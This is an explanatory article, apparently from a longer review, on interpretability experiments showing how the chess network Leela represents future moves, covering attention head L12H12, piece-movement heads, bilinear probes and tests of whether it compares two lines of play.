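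One possible reason is the same as for the obvious reply. The rook stands on d4 in both positions, and much of what Leela stores there may be the same in both runs, while the consequences of moving it to h4 change. The policy head's arithmetic may also contribute. All of a knight's moves, of which there can be eight, share its square's source vector, whereas usually only a few pieces can reach g6. Strengthening the target vector therefore favors a single move more precisely. This makes a preference for target squares plausible but doesn't explain why it is so strong, since Leela could still use the 768 numbers on the source square to store information about particular destinations.

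## How do attention heads carry information along a line of play?

Leela moves information between squares only in its attention steps. If the knight move depends on h4 in the middle layers and on g6 in the late ones, at least one attention head must carry information from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues found that one head, L12H12, often does this, and that a larger group of heads seems to compute what a piece would do once it reached a future square.

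### Finding L12H12

To search the network's 360 heads, Jenner and colleagues patched the output of one head at a time, as they had done with the squares.

L12H12 had a much larger average effect than any other head. It is head 12 of layer 12, counting both from 0, and only two layers come after it. Vasil Georgiev, one of the paper's authors, was the first to notice the head and guess what it does.

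The guess came from the head's attention pattern. For each query square i, a head computes

output(i) = Σ A(i, j) · v(j)

where the sum runs over all 64 squares j, A(i, j) is the attention entry with i as query and j as key, and v(j) is a list of 32 numbers that the head computes from square j's residual stream. The network expands the result to 768 numbers and adds it to square i's residual stream. If A(g6, h4) is close to 1, nearly everything that g6 receives through this head comes from h4.

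In L12H12, the entry with the 1st move's target as query and the 3rd move's target as key is the largest of the head's 4,096 entries in 29.8% of the puzzles. If every entry were equally likely to be the largest, this would happen in about 0.02% of puzzles.

Jenner and colleagues describe this as moving information "backward in time" because it goes from the square of a later move to the square of an earlier one. "Time" here means the order of moves on the board. The network does all of this in a single pass over the current position.

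### Removing a single entry

A large attention entry doesn't prove that the network uses the information it carries, so Jenner and colleagues tested this by setting the entry to zero and changing nothing else in the network. In the running example, this removes one term, A(g6, h4) · v(h4), from the sum for g6. The h4 vector keeps its information, and other heads can still carry it elsewhere.

In more than 10% of the puzzles, removing this entry lowers the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5. A reduction of 1.5 would lower a move's probability from 50% to about 18%. Jenner and colleagues stress that the intervention is small, changing only one of the network's 1,474,560 attention entries (15 × 24 × 64 × 64).

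That figure makes the result look a little more surprising than it is. When the entry is close to 1, setting it to zero removes almost everything that L12H12 adds to g6, one of the two squares from which the policy head computes the knight move's logit. So it would be fairer to describe the intervention as blocking the contribution of one head, near the end of the network, to an important square.

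Jenner and colleagues also removed the other 4,095 entries of L12H12 all at once, which had a much smaller effect than removing the single entry that brings information from h4 to g6. Most of the 4,095 had little chance to matter, since 4,032 of them bring information to squares other than g6, and only two layers remain to carry it further. But 63 bring information to g6 from squares other than h4, and another 64 bring it to the square where the knight stands. Since removing these along with the rest still had less effect, L12H12 matters in these puzzles mostly because of the information it takes from the 3rd move's target.

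The head is in layer 12, which also fits the results from patching squares. At about that layer, patching the 1st move's target square starts to have a larger effect than patching the 3rd move's.

However, L12H12 can't be the only route. In most puzzles the reduction is less than 1.5, and in about 70% the entry isn't the largest in the head. The average effect of disabling L12H12 (0.49, measured on the value head) is only about a quarter of the effect of patching the 3rd move's target (1.88, measured on the policy head). The two interventions are too different for an exact comparison, but the gap suggests that much of the information on h4 reaches the output in other ways. Jenner and colleagues expect that other heads also carry information from later moves to earlier ones.

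Sandmann and colleagues repeated the ablation for solved puzzles and for forgotten ones, where Leela ends up playing the wrong move. Even in the forgotten puzzles, removing the entry lowers the correct move's log-odds by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of cases.

### Where the single-entry result fails

The ablation of L12H12 is the only experiment by Jenner and colleagues whose result changes qualitatively, rather than just weakening, when the 1st and 2nd moves land on different squares. In these positions, removing the attention entry from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st's does less damage than removing the head's other 4,095 entries.

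This reversal occurs because the single entry matters less in these puzzles, as one would expect from the other experiments, and the other 4,095 entries matter more than they do in the dataset as a whole. No other ablation in the paper shows such an increase. Jenner and colleagues suggest that L12H12 may have a different function in these positions. The head also seems less important here, since patching all of it has a much smaller effect.

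Jenner and colleagues also considered whether the information might go to the 2nd move's target instead of the 1st's. In the running example, both moves land on g6, so an entry from h4 to g6 could just as well connect the rook's move to the pawn's. To separate these possibilities, they used puzzles where the two targets differ. Removing the entry from the 3rd move's target to the 2nd's had an even smaller effect than removing the entry to the 1st's. This makes the 1st move's target the more likely destination in the other puzzles too, but the evidence is indirect because the head may be doing something else in the positions they tested.

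The clearest evidence that information follows a specific route through the network comes only from puzzles where the opponent replies on the square the player has just moved to. Most of these puzzles involve sacrifices.

### Heads that follow the moves of a piece

Carrying information from h4 to g6 helps only if h4 holds useful information. For Leela to judge the knight sacrifice by looking ahead, some part of the network has to work out that a rook on h4 would give mate.

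Jenner and colleagues found heads that could help carry information along a line of play. In many heads, each square attends mostly to the squares that one kind of piece could reach from it. In a "knight head", for example, a1 would take most of its information from b3 and c2. They looked through attention patterns in random positions and identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, which they call piece-movement heads. These 78 heads, out of 360 in total, are spread fairly evenly over the 15 layers.

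Pawns, kings and queens are harder to study. Jenner and colleagues found weaker signs of heads for these pieces but left them out. Pawns move and capture differently, and separate heads seem to cover the two cases. Few puzzles in the dataset begin with a king move. At most a handful of heads follow the queen's moves, and Jenner and colleagues suspect that Leela handles queens mainly by combining rook heads and bishop heads.

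Piece-movement heads could be useful for look-ahead because their patterns for a square don't require the piece to be on it. Jenner and colleagues plotted the patterns for randomly chosen squares, most of which would not have held the relevant piece. So a rook head can connect h4 with the rest of the h-file while the rook is still on d4. If the h4 vector contains information about a rook arriving, rook heads can pass that information to the squares the rook would attack from h4, including the king's square.

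The test of this idea removes the consequences of the 3rd move but tries to leave the move itself intact:

1. Take the piece that makes the 3rd move, such as a rook, and select all the heads that follow its moves.
2. In each of those heads, find every entry with the 3rd move's target as the key. These entries carry information out of that square.
3. Keep the entry that leads to the 3rd move's source square, so that the network can still connect the two squares of the move.
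4. Set all the others to zero, and measure the log-odds of the correct 1st move.

In the running example, this would block information from leaving h4 through any rook head, except to d4. Leela could still represent the rook's move to h4, but the rook heads could no longer carry that information to the king's square. Jenner and colleagues use this puzzle to explain the method, but it isn't part of the experiment because it ends in mate on the third move. They included only puzzles whose principal variation is longer than three moves, so that there was still something to work out after the third move.

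The ablation lowers the log-odds of the correct move by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, far more than the 10% for the single entry in L12H12. But the intervention is also far larger, removing 29 × 63 = 1,827 entries across the whole depth of the network for a rook move. The two percentages also come from different sets of puzzles, so they can't show which mechanism matters more.

Removing so many entries might disrupt the network regardless of what they carried, so Jenner and colleagues ran two controls. In one, they kept the same square but used the heads for other kinds of piece, such as knight and bishop heads when the 3rd move is a rook move. In the other, they blocked information from a random square instead. Both had little effect, so the damage depends on having both the right square and the right kind of piece.

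The control with other pieces is stronger than the one with random squares. Blocking a random square does little, as expected, because such a square is usually unimportant. But the 3rd move's target square matters, and information can leave it through bishop heads as easily as through rook heads. When a rook will move there, only the rook heads matter, which suggests that Leela processes the square differently depending on which piece will move to it.

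The result could also be explained without look-ahead. The ablation starts in the first layer, where rook heads probably help establish simple facts about the current position, such as which pieces stand on the same open file. Zeroing the entries out of h4 keeps the rook heads from passing the other squares on that file information about whether h4 is occupied. A network that recognised a detailed pattern without looking ahead, with a rook able to swing to an open file next to a trapped king, would need the same facts, so the ablation would hurt it too. The bishop and knight heads would also matter less to it, because the pattern involves rook lines. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that piece-movement heads probably have many simpler functions unrelated to look-ahead. Limiting the ablation to the middle layers, after the network has had time to gather basic facts about the board, would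 better separate the two explanations.

The experiment also doesn't show the complete route the information takes. If Leela uses look-ahead in the running example, information about the rook has to reach the king's square, and the result has to come back to h4 or go directly to g6. L12H12 can account only for the last step. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their paper doesn't describe precisely how this works.

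### L12H12 in longer lines

Most of the puzzles are three moves long, so the first experiments could not show whether L12H12 is tied to the 3rd move. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz removed individual entries of the head in puzzles of five and seven moves and found that it also carries information from the targets of the 5th and 7th moves to those of earlier moves.

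The information the head carries depends on how the targets of three successive moves relate. The head responds most strongly to the pattern of a 112 puzzle, less to that of a 123 puzzle and hardly at all to that of a 122 puzzle, which is the same order as for patching squares. Cruz also writes these patterns as AAC, ABC and ACC, because each can start at any of the player's moves.

Among three-move puzzles, patching the whole head has its largest effect in the 112 group, where the average reduction is 0.73, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to about 33%. No other head has as large an average effect in any three-move group. No single head has a strong effect in the 122 or 123 group.

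In 11223 puzzles, which have two sacrifices, the AAC pattern occurs twice, in moves 1 to 3 and in moves 3 to 5. Removing single entries shows that L12H12 carries information from the 5th move's target to the targets of the 1st and 3rd moves. The entry from the 3rd move's target to the 1st's matters less here than in any other group that starts with 112. Cruz concludes that when the pattern occurs more than once, the later occurrence usually takes precedence. In 11234 puzzles, where moves 3 to 5 have the ABC pattern, the head also carries information from the 5th move's target to the 1st's, but less of it.

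The effects are smaller for the 7th move. In three groups (1123334, 1111234 and 1123456), the head has a small but measurable role in carrying information from the target of the 7th move to the target of the 1st. In most other seven-move groups, it mainly carries information from the targets of the 3rd and 5th moves.

Cruz takes this as evidence that Leela has learned a general mechanism, which applies to moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7 alike. This would be efficient to learn, since the relation between a sacrifice and its follow-up is the same at every depth. But the evidence is also consistent with the head not representing the order of moves at all. L12H12 might connect any square where a piece is about to be lost with any square where something decisive could happen, which would give the same results for the 3rd, 5th and 7th moves without tracking which comes first. When Leela has no clear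 preference between two lines of play, the head seems to work on each of them separately.

### Puzzles that don't fit

In an appendix, Cruz reports several groups of puzzles that contradict the rule. The clearest is 12334, where moves 3 to 5 have the AAC pattern and moves 1 to 3 have only the weaker ABC pattern. Under the rule, the head should mainly carry information from the 5th move's target, but it instead carries information from the 3rd move's target to the 1st move's target.

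In 12344 puzzles, moves 1 to 3 have the ABC pattern, so removing the entry from the 3rd move's target to the 1st's should have an effect. Cruz found none and writes that the head seems to have an entirely different function there. Removing the entry also has no effect in the seven-move groups that start with 123. The head matters in two seven-move groups, 1112345 and 1234567, but it carries information between squares that aren't targets of any move in the line.

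Nearly all of these exceptions begin with 123, where the first two moves land on different squares. This is consistent with the reversal that Jenner and colleagues found in such puzzles, and it suggests that the opening sacrifice matters more for L12H12's usual behaviour than Cruz's rule implies. A rule based only on the last three moves would predict similar behaviour for 12334 and 11223.

The groups that fit the rule also support it less than they seem to, because Cruz formulated the rule after seeing their results and did not test it on new puzzles. But the analysis covers every group with at least 50 puzzles, so the rule doesn't rest on a few hand-picked cases.

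### Other heads, and the role of checkmate

Patching heads one at a time in five-move puzzles reveals four more heads that matter in particular groups of puzzles. Cruz then removed single entries in each head to see which squares it connects.

| Head | Puzzles where it matters | What it carries |
|---|---|---|
| L12H12 | 112, and longer lines such as 11223, 11233 and 11234 | Information from the 3rd, 5th or 7th move's target to earlier targets |
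| L12H17 | Five-move lines such as 11234 and 11231 | Almost only information from the 3rd move's target to the 1st's |
| L13H3 | Five-move lines such as 11223 and 11233 | The same, but with a weaker effect |
| L11H10 and L11H13 | 111, 11111 and 11112 | Very little between the targets of the line |

L12H17 has little effect in three-move puzzles. It matters most when the line starts with 112 (the first two moves land on the same square and the 3rd on another) and the 4th and 5th moves land on different squares, especially if the 5th move returns to the square of the 1st. In those 11231 puzzles, Leela depends on L12H17 more than on L12H12. L13H3 handles lines that also start with 112 but have two successive later moves that land on the same square.

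Cruz's descriptions of L12H17 are not fully consistent. One appendix gives the rule above, while another lists 11222 and 12223 as groups that respond strongly to L12H17 and hardly at all to L12H12. Neither group fits the rule, because the last two moves in 11222 share a square and the first two in 12223 do not. There is good evidence that L12H17 carries information from the 3rd move's target, but it is uncertain under what conditions it does so.

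L11H10 and L11H13 are harder to interpret. Patching them has an effect in puzzles of type 111, where all three moves land on the same square, as in a series of captures. Because the 1st and 3rd moves have the same target, a head has nothing to carry between them. These heads might help work out which side comes out ahead in an exchange, for instance by counting attackers and defenders, but no published experiment has tested this.

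Cruz splits the 112 puzzles by whether their lines contain checkmate. The entry from the 3rd move's target to the 1st's matters much more in lines that do. In five-move puzzles, L12H12 also carries more information backward along the line when it contains checkmate. L12H17, by contrast, tends to matter more in puzzles without checkmate.

L12H12 matters more when a sacrifice forces checkmate than when it wins back a queen, while L12H17 matters less. These opposite results favor Cruz's view that Leela processes the two kinds of position differently. The L12H12 result alone might not require a special mechanism for mate. A sacrifice that forces mate often has no other merit, so an intervention that hides the mate would leave little reason to play it. A sacrifice that wins back a queen may also improve the player's position in ways the intervention doesn't hide. But if this were the whole explanation,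 L12H17 should also matter more before checkmate.

L12H12 matters most before checkmate, which fits look-ahead and pattern recognition equally well. Checkmate is the only outcome a network could establish with certainty by looking ahead, because nothing follows it. It also has the most recognisable patterns, which chess players learn by name.

### Heads in a network with adjustable skill

All of these results come from one network, T82. Researchers have not tested for heads like L12H12 in other chess transformers. However, *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, September 2026) reports something similar to the piece-movement heads in Maia-3, a network with 23 million parameters that imitates human players. Like Leela, Maia-3 treats each square as a token. It also takes an Elo rating as an input, so it can imitate a beginner or an expert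 without any change to its weights.

Litman removed each of the 128 heads in Maia-3's eight layers in turn, at 19 skill settings from 700 to 2500, and measured the effect on the logits of particular moves. The main test used forks in which one piece attacks the king and queen at once. As the skill setting rises, the heads that matter lie deeper in the network on average, by 0.88 layers for knight forks and 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. Two heads in the later layers, L5H2 and L7H12, account for much of the shift in knight forks. Their effects grow four- to eightfold between the lowest and highest settings, and at 2500 they make up 30% of all heads' total effect.

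L5H2 closely resembles the knight heads in Leela. Its attention follows the knight's moves and is strongest from the square of a valuable piece to a square where a knight would fork that piece and another. This description comes from a single randomly generated position, so it is less certain than the ablation results. Still, it suggests that T82 is not the only network with heads organised around a piece's moves.

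The parallel with look-ahead is weaker. Litman also compared the shift for the solutions of Lichess puzzles with the shift for the best other move in the same position. The shift for the solutions is larger by 0.15 layers for mates in one, 0.10 for mates in two and 0.12 for mates in three, with overlapping margins of error. For sacrifices, where the signs of look-ahead in Leela are strongest, the difference is indistinguishable from zero. Raising the skill setting therefore doesn't increase the use of deeper heads especially for longer lines or sacrifices. This doesn't conflict with the findings on Leela, because Litman measured how the depth of the computation changes with skill, and Maia-3 could look ahead at every setting. The study did not test whether Maia-3, when it chooses a fork, represents the capture of the queen two moves later.

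## Can later moves be read out of the network, and how many?

The experiments so far show that Leela's choice of the knight move depends on something stored on h4, but they don't identify what it is. If the h4 vector represents the rook's later arrival, that move should be recoverable from the activations. Jenner and colleagues tried to recover it with a probe, a small model trained on the activations.

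### From an attention score to a probe

The design of the probe comes from L12H12. To work out how much information g6 should take from h4, the head turns each of the two squares' vectors into 32 numbers and takes the dot product:

score = (Wk h(t₃)) · (Wq h(t₁))

Here t₁ and t₃ are the target squares of the 1st and 3rd moves, which are g6 and h4 in the running example. h(t₁) and h(t₃) are their vectors of 768 numbers after layer 11, which layer 12 receives as its input. Wq and Wk are the head's query and key matrices, each with 32 rows and 768 columns. (The formula printed in the paper pairs the matrices with the opposite squares, which makes no difference to the probe.)

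This score is already a rough guide to where the 3rd move will land. But training shaped the head to help choose moves, and identifying the 3rd move's target was never its objective. Jenner and colleagues therefore kept the form of the score and trained new matrices for the purpose:

Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax over y of [(U h(y)) · (V h(t₁)) + c]

The candidate y ranges over all 64 squares, and h(y) is its vector after the probed layer. V turns the vector of the 1st move's target into 32 numbers, and U does the same for each candidate. Softmax converts the 64 scores into probabilities by dividing each e^score by the sum of all 64. As written, the learned constant c is the same for every square, so it cancels out in the softmax.

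Such a probe is called bilinear because the score is linear in each of the two vectors when the other is fixed. It scores how well each square pairs with g6 specifically. A probe that scored each square separately could at best detect that a later move might land on h4, without linking it to the knight's move.

A second probe of the same form, with its own matrices, finds the square the piece comes from:

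Pr(s₃ = y | t₃) = softmax over y of [(U′ h(y)) · (V′ h(t₃)) + c′]

where s₃ is the 3rd move's source square. The researchers trained this probe with the true t₃, but in the test it receives the square that the first probe predicted. They took t₁ from Leela's own policy output.

The real probes also leave out smolgen, the module that adds a term to every attention score. Jenner and colleagues note that even without smolgen, the dot product between the two squares is enough to read off the 3rd move's target.

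### A toy example

Suppose the board has only three squares and each square's vector has three numbers. The first number is large where a decisive move could land, the second where a player is about to sacrifice a piece, and the third where a rook stands. (The numbers in the real network have no such labels.) Suppose also that each matrix has one row and picks out one of these numbers: U the first, V the second, U′ the third, and V′ the first.

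To find the target, V picks out the second number of g6, which is 2, so each candidate's score is its first number times 2. To find the source, V′ picks out the first number of h4, also 2, so each candidate's score is its third number times 2.

| Square | Vector | Target score | Target probability | Source score | Source probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g6 | (0, 2, 0) | 0 | 1.6% | 0 | 1.8% |
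| h4 | (2, 0, 0) | 4 | 86.7% | 0 | 1.8% |
| d4 | (1, 0, 2) | 2 | 11.7% | 4 | 96.5% |

The example probes predict a move from d4 to h4. The real probes work the same way, but have 64 candidates and add up 32 products for each score.

### How accurate the probe is

Jenner and colleagues trained the probes on 70% of their puzzles, about 15,750, and tested them on the rest. They trained separate probes for the activations after each layer. The rank of 32, which is the number of rows in each matrix, matches the size of Leela's attention heads, but other values worked about equally well.

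The probe's accuracy mostly rises from layer to layer and peaks at 92% (±1 point) after layer 12. Guessing at random among the 64 squares would be right 1.6% of the time. A peak there makes sense because L12H12 has by then copied information from h4 to g6 in many puzzles, and the probe compares the vectors of those two squares.

The abstract gives the 92% as the accuracy for the whole move, but the results section gives it as the accuracy for the target square alone. Accuracy for the whole move can't be higher than for the target square, but it is probably not much lower, since usually only a few of a player's pieces can reach a given square.

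In the late-2026 revision of their paper, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the experiment on their 23,601 solved puzzles and reached 90%. Since they used the original network, the result doesn't depend on the retraining. (Even for puzzles that Leela gets wrong after finding the right move in a middle layer, their probes reached up to 79%.)

The probe's 92% accuracy also can't come from sacrifices alone. The 1st and 2nd moves land on the same square in 83% of the puzzles. Even if the probe was right in all of those, it would have to be right in about 53% of the others to reach 92% overall, assuming the test set has the same mix.

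Accuracy can be this high only because the filters keep puzzles with a single best line, so the 3rd move doesn't depend on an unpredictable reply. Accuracy in ordinary positions could be much lower.

### What the random network rules out

A probe can be accurate because it has itself learned to solve the problem. The first probe's two matrices contain 49,152 numbers, more than three for every training puzzle. With that many, the probe could in principle learn some chess from the positions of the pieces, which are still present in the activations.

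To check this, Jenner and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Leela with random weights, which receives the same board but has learned nothing. The probe reached 15% accuracy, give or take 2 points. This is well above chance, perhaps because a probe can learn which squares often follow which. After a sacrifice next to a castled king, for example, the next move often lands near the king. But the gap between 15% and 92% shows that most of the accuracy depends on what Leela learned in training.

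The random-network control doesn't show that Leela learned to represent future moves. A trained network also computes features of the present position, such as which lines lead to the king and which pieces defend it, and a probe might combine these to guess where the 3rd move will land. A random network lacks these features, so the control can't measure how accurate such guesses would be. A stricter control would probe a trained network that can't solve the puzzles, such as Little Demon 2. If that probe also did well, features that don't require look-ahead could account for much of the 92% accuracy.

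A more specific alternative explanation is that the probe might be reading out a move the network is considering for the current turn. The 3rd move is often legal from the start. In the running example, the rook could go to h4 immediately, so the h4 vector might represent that move as an alternative to the knight move.

A solved puzzle from Sandmann and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell whether the network is considering a move for the current turn or has stored it as a later move. The winning line is knight to g3 with check, pawn takes knight, rook to h6 mate. They ran the policy head on the activations of every layer to see which move the network favoured at each stage. After layer 12, the top choice was an immediate rook to h6, with a probability of 51.7% against 28.0% for the knight move. The final output gave the knight move 87.5%. They describe the rook move as a positional idea,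 but it's also the third move of the winning line. The policy head treats every move as a candidate for the current turn, so it would produce the same reading if the network had stored rook to h6 as a later move.

The patching results suggest that the 3rd move's target square holds information about more than a rival move. If it held only that, patching the square should on average weaken the rival and help the correct move, but it makes the correct move much less likely. Probing only puzzles where the 3rd move is illegal in the starting position would test this more directly.

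### Probes for the 2nd to the 7th move

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz trained probes for the target squares of other moves in the line. Cruz calls them linear probes in the main text but describes bilinear ones in an appendix. The results cover two groups of puzzles, labeled 12345 and 1123456, where each new digit marks a new target square.

Cruz plots the accuracies as curves but gives no figures in the text. In both groups, accuracy falls for moves further ahead. In the 12345 group, the probes find the squares of both sides' moves with what Cruz calls high accuracy, generally peaking at layer 13. In the 1123456 group, accuracy for the 7th move is low and, in Cruz's words, "only slightly better than for the random chess model".

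Accuracy also drops sharply after the last layer. Cruz suggests this happens because the output heads no longer need the later moves. The drop fits the idea that Leela uses future moves as intermediate results, which the last layer can discard once they have influenced the first move.

The random network does noticeably better on the 1st and 2nd moves than on later ones. Cruz attributes this to biases or common patterns in chess openings, but a simpler explanation is that these moves are closer to the current position. A probe can often guess an early move from where the pieces are now, whereas the 5th move depends on four moves that haven't been played yet. Accuracy on each move should therefore be compared with the random network's accuracy on the same move.

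The low accuracy for the 7th move is hard to interpret because the probe was trained on far fewer puzzles than the 15,750 that Jenner and colleagues used. Its training puzzles came from the 1123456 group, which is only part of a dataset of about 2,200 puzzles. The information might be present in a form that a probe can't learn to decode from so few examples.

Later moves in the line are also less predictable. For the seven-move puzzles, Cruz required Leela to give at least 50% to each of the first three moves but set no minimum for the last four. If each of the opponent's three replies were predictable 80% of the time, and every unexpected reply led to a different 7th move, even a perfect calculator would predict the 7th move correctly only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Some of the decline with distance would therefore appear no matter how far ahead Leela looked.

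### Why the opponent's moves can be decoded

Probes can find the squares of the opponent's moves even though patching those squares has little effect. Patching misses information that is the same in the original and altered positions, but a probe can still find it if the activations are consistently related to the answer.

Suppose one number in a square's vector is 3 whenever Leela predicts that Black's king will move there, and close to 0 otherwise. If Black's reply is equally obvious in both positions, the number is 3 in both, so patching replaces 3 with 3 and the output stays the same. A probe trained on many puzzles can still use the number to find the right square.

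Only the 12345 group provides useful evidence about the 2nd move. In the 1123456 group, the 2nd move always lands on the same square as the 1st, so a probe that finds the 1st move's square also finds the 2nd's.

Decoding the reply doesn't show that Leela uses it to choose the 1st move. The information could be a by-product of general facts about the position, such as which enemy pieces can capture on a square. The 2nd move can also be decoded relatively well from the random network, which suggests that part of the answer is already visible on the board.

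The 4th move, which is the opponent's, is harder to decode than the player's 5th. If Leela worked through the line one move at a time, one might expect the reverse, because the 5th move depends on the 4th. Cruz suggests that the network represents the opponent's moves less directly or with more uncertainty.

The selection of puzzles may also explain the difference. The player's 5th move is the only winning one, but the filters require a predictable reply only at the 2nd move. A king in check on the 4th move might have two squares to go to, with the queen giving mate on the same square either way, so the 5th move would be certain even though the 4th was not. Comparing the probes only on puzzles where the 4th move is forced would show whether the difference remains.

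### Patching the 5th and 7th moves' squares

Cruz patched the targets of the 5th and 7th moves in every group with at least 50 puzzles to see whether the choice of the 1st move depends on these later moves. The effect of the 5th move's target is more than negligible in most five-move groups, but its size varies widely. It's strongest in 11223 puzzles, which have two sacrifices, and very small in 11233 puzzles, where the player's 5th move captures a piece that has just moved.

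Both results fit Cruz's rule about the last three target squares. Each row of the table below is ordered by effect size.

| Target patched | Weakest | Middle | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd move | 122 | 123 | 112 |
| 5th move | 11233 | 11234 | 11223 |
| 5th move | 11122 | 11123 | 11112 |
| 5th move | 12344 | 12345 | 12334 |
| 7th move | 1123344 | 1123345 and 1123334, about equal | |
| 7th move | 1123455 | 1123456 and 1123445, about equal | |

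The three rows for the 5th move all follow the order found in three-move puzzles. If the order within each row were random, all three would match once in 216 times (6 × 6 × 6). This is fairly good evidence that the 5th move's target matters for reasons similar to the 3rd's, although Cruz chose which comparisons to make after seeing the results. In the seven-move puzzles, the group expected to show the weakest effect does, but the other two groups can't be told apart.

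The order also doesn't always hold for earlier moves in longer lines. Patching the 3rd move's target has about the same effect in 11223, 12223 and 12334 puzzles, though the rule predicts clear differences. In some other groups, the 1st and 5th moves have the same target square, so patching can't separate their effects. Patching this shared square has a larger effect than usual, as one would expect if it held information about both moves.

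Small groups make all these comparisons uncertain. Jenner and colleagues report an average effect of 1.88 with a margin of error of 0.04 over about 22,500 puzzles, which implies a standard deviation of about 3 across puzzles. With the same spread, the average for a group of 50 puzzles would have a margin of error of about 0.85, nearly half the effect they measured. Effects for later moves may vary less because they are smaller, but a group of 50 is still too small to detect small differences reliably. The shaded bands in Cruz's plots show how much individual puzzles vary, so they don't directly give the uncertainty of a group's average.

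### Does Leela look seven moves ahead?

According to Cruz's abstract, the network can process information about positions "up to seven moves ahead". Each of these moves is a ply, or single turn. A line of seven plies contains four moves by the player and three replies, so a chess player would call it a four-move combination. The count includes the move Leela is choosing, so the seventh move comes six plies after that one.

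The evidence for the 7th move is weak. The probe does only slightly better than on a random network, and Cruz describes the effect of patching the 7th move's target as small but not negligible in most groups, without giving a figure. In Jenner and colleagues' data, the most sensitive unrelated square in each puzzle had an average effect of 0.55 at layer 10, and a small effect at the 7th move's target might not exceed that. The attention head L12H12 carries information from the 7th move's target in only three groups, and the effect there is also small. Cruz concludes that the 7th move is probably near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

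But a weak signal for the 7th move may come from the puzzles rather than from a limit on how far ahead Leela can look. In many seven-move puzzles, the 1st move may already look best because of what happens by the 3rd or 5th, such as the player winning back a sacrificed rook. Leela could then choose the 1st move without using the 7th, even if it can represent it. The best test would use puzzles where the 1st move works only because of the 7th and looks bad if the line is judged at any earlier point.

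The 5th move has better support, though the evidence comes from one paper. Its target has a strong effect in some groups, and probes can decode it well when all five moves land on different squares. In a later replication, Sandmann and colleagues combined the targets of the 3rd and all later moves, so their results don't show whether the 5th or 7th matters separately.

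## Does the network weigh several lines of play against each other?

The experiments so far follow a single line of play, the best one. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares it with others, and their results fit at least two procedures, only one of which would be search. Erik Jenner, the paper's first author, described both in the podcast interview AXRP *38.3* (2024). The network might start from an attractive later move, such as a checkmate, and pick the current move that prepares it. Or it might search by working out a good follow-up to each of several current moves and rating the moves by those follow-ups.

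Distinguishing these procedures requires positions with two promising lines. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz built a dataset of such positions and concluded that Leela considers more than one line.

### Two lines in one puzzle

Each of the two lines, A and B, consists of a first move by the player, a reply and a third move. Cruz looked for puzzles in which Leela was undecided between the two first moves, giving each a probability of at least 30%, but confident of the moves that followed, and found 609. One of the lines had to be the puzzle's principal variation, since otherwise Leela would not be close to solving it. The player's four target squares had to be different, so that patching one would disturb only one of the player's moves.

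Each altered position also had to spoil both first moves, because spoiling only A would bias every patch towards B.

Patching the target square of the 1st move in line A or B consistently raised the odds of the other line's 1st move by a large amount. Patching the target square of either line's 3rd move also often raised the odds of the other line's 1st move.

The sample is small, with four plotted groups of 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles, two of which fall below the minimum of 50 that the rest of the paper uses. The effects are also smaller than in the experiments with one line. Cruz attributes this largely to Leela splitting its probability between the lines. The lack of checkmates in this dataset may also contribute, since L12H12 matters most before mate. In half to two thirds of the puzzles, Leela gives one first move a clearly higher probability than the other, so many of the puzzles are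 less balanced than intended.

### Why the rival's 3rd move is better evidence

Patching the target square of B's 1st move helps A, but this would also happen in a network that chose moves purely by pattern recognition. B's logit depends directly on that square, so damaging the square's vector tends to lower the logit, and the softmax then raises A's probability even if nothing about A has changed.

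The target square of B's third move does not directly affect the logit of B's first move. If patching that square helps A, Leela probably normally uses information there to rate B's first move. This suggests that Leela looks ahead along both lines in the same pass, as it would have to in order to compare them. General damage to the network would not explain why patching one line's squares favours the other line.

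But a network can follow two lines without comparing them internally. It might score each first move separately, using only that move's own line, and leave the rest to the softmax. Alternatively, what it finds along B might change the score it gives to A. Suppose moves A and B both have a logit of 2, and an unrelated move C has a logit of 0. A patch on the target of B's 3rd move lowers B's logit by 1:

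| | A | B | C | A's probability divided by C's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | 46.8% | 46.8% | 6.3% | 7.4 |
| After, if the network scores moves separately | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 7.4 |
| After, if B's decline also raises A's logit by 0.5 | 76.6% | 17.1% | 6.3% | 12.2 |

A's probability rises whether the network scores the moves separately or compares them. The ratio of A's probability to C's changes only if the patch affects A's logit or C's, because the softmax sets that ratio to e^(logit of A − logit of C). Cruz measured A's log-odds, which rise whenever B's logit falls, so the experiment can't distinguish the two cases.

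The softmax also limits how much A can gain from B's decline alone. If A and B each have 30% and other moves share the remaining 40%, removing B raises A only to 43%, a change of 0.56 in log-odds. This may partly explain why the effects are small. A larger rise in such a puzzle would be evidence that the patch had also changed A's own score.

A move's probability or rank can improve just because the network has lowered its score for a rival move. Litman avoided this problem in the Maia-3 experiments by measuring the change in a single move's logit, which doesn't depend on how the network rates other moves. Raw logits have a different weakness, because adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change the output. The ratio of move A's probability to that of an unrelated move avoids both problems, and Cruz's puzzles would be enough to measure it.

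### What L12H12 does in each line

Cruz also removed single entries of L12H12. The head appears to carry information within each line, from A's 3rd move to A's 1st and from B's 3rd move to B's 1st. Removing entries that connect the two lines has no significant effect. This is consistent with the network scoring each line separately, but a comparison could take place in other heads or in the two layers after this one.

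The pattern is less clear when both lines end in checkmate. Cruz found no 112 puzzles in the Lichess database in which Leela's top two moves both force mate on the 3rd move, so Cruz composed some by hand. In one of them, Leela chose neither mate, and L12H12 attended only weakly to the squares involved. When Cruz changed the position to make the competing rook moves less attractive, Leela preferred the mating moves, and the head attended to their squares much more strongly.

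In these positions, L12H12 also connects the third move of one line with the first move of the other. This might be a sign that the network compares the two lines, but it would also happen if the head doesn't represent the order of moves, which its behaviour in longer lines didn't rule out. Cruz notes that such positions may be so rare that none appeared in Leela's training.

### Two routes to the same result

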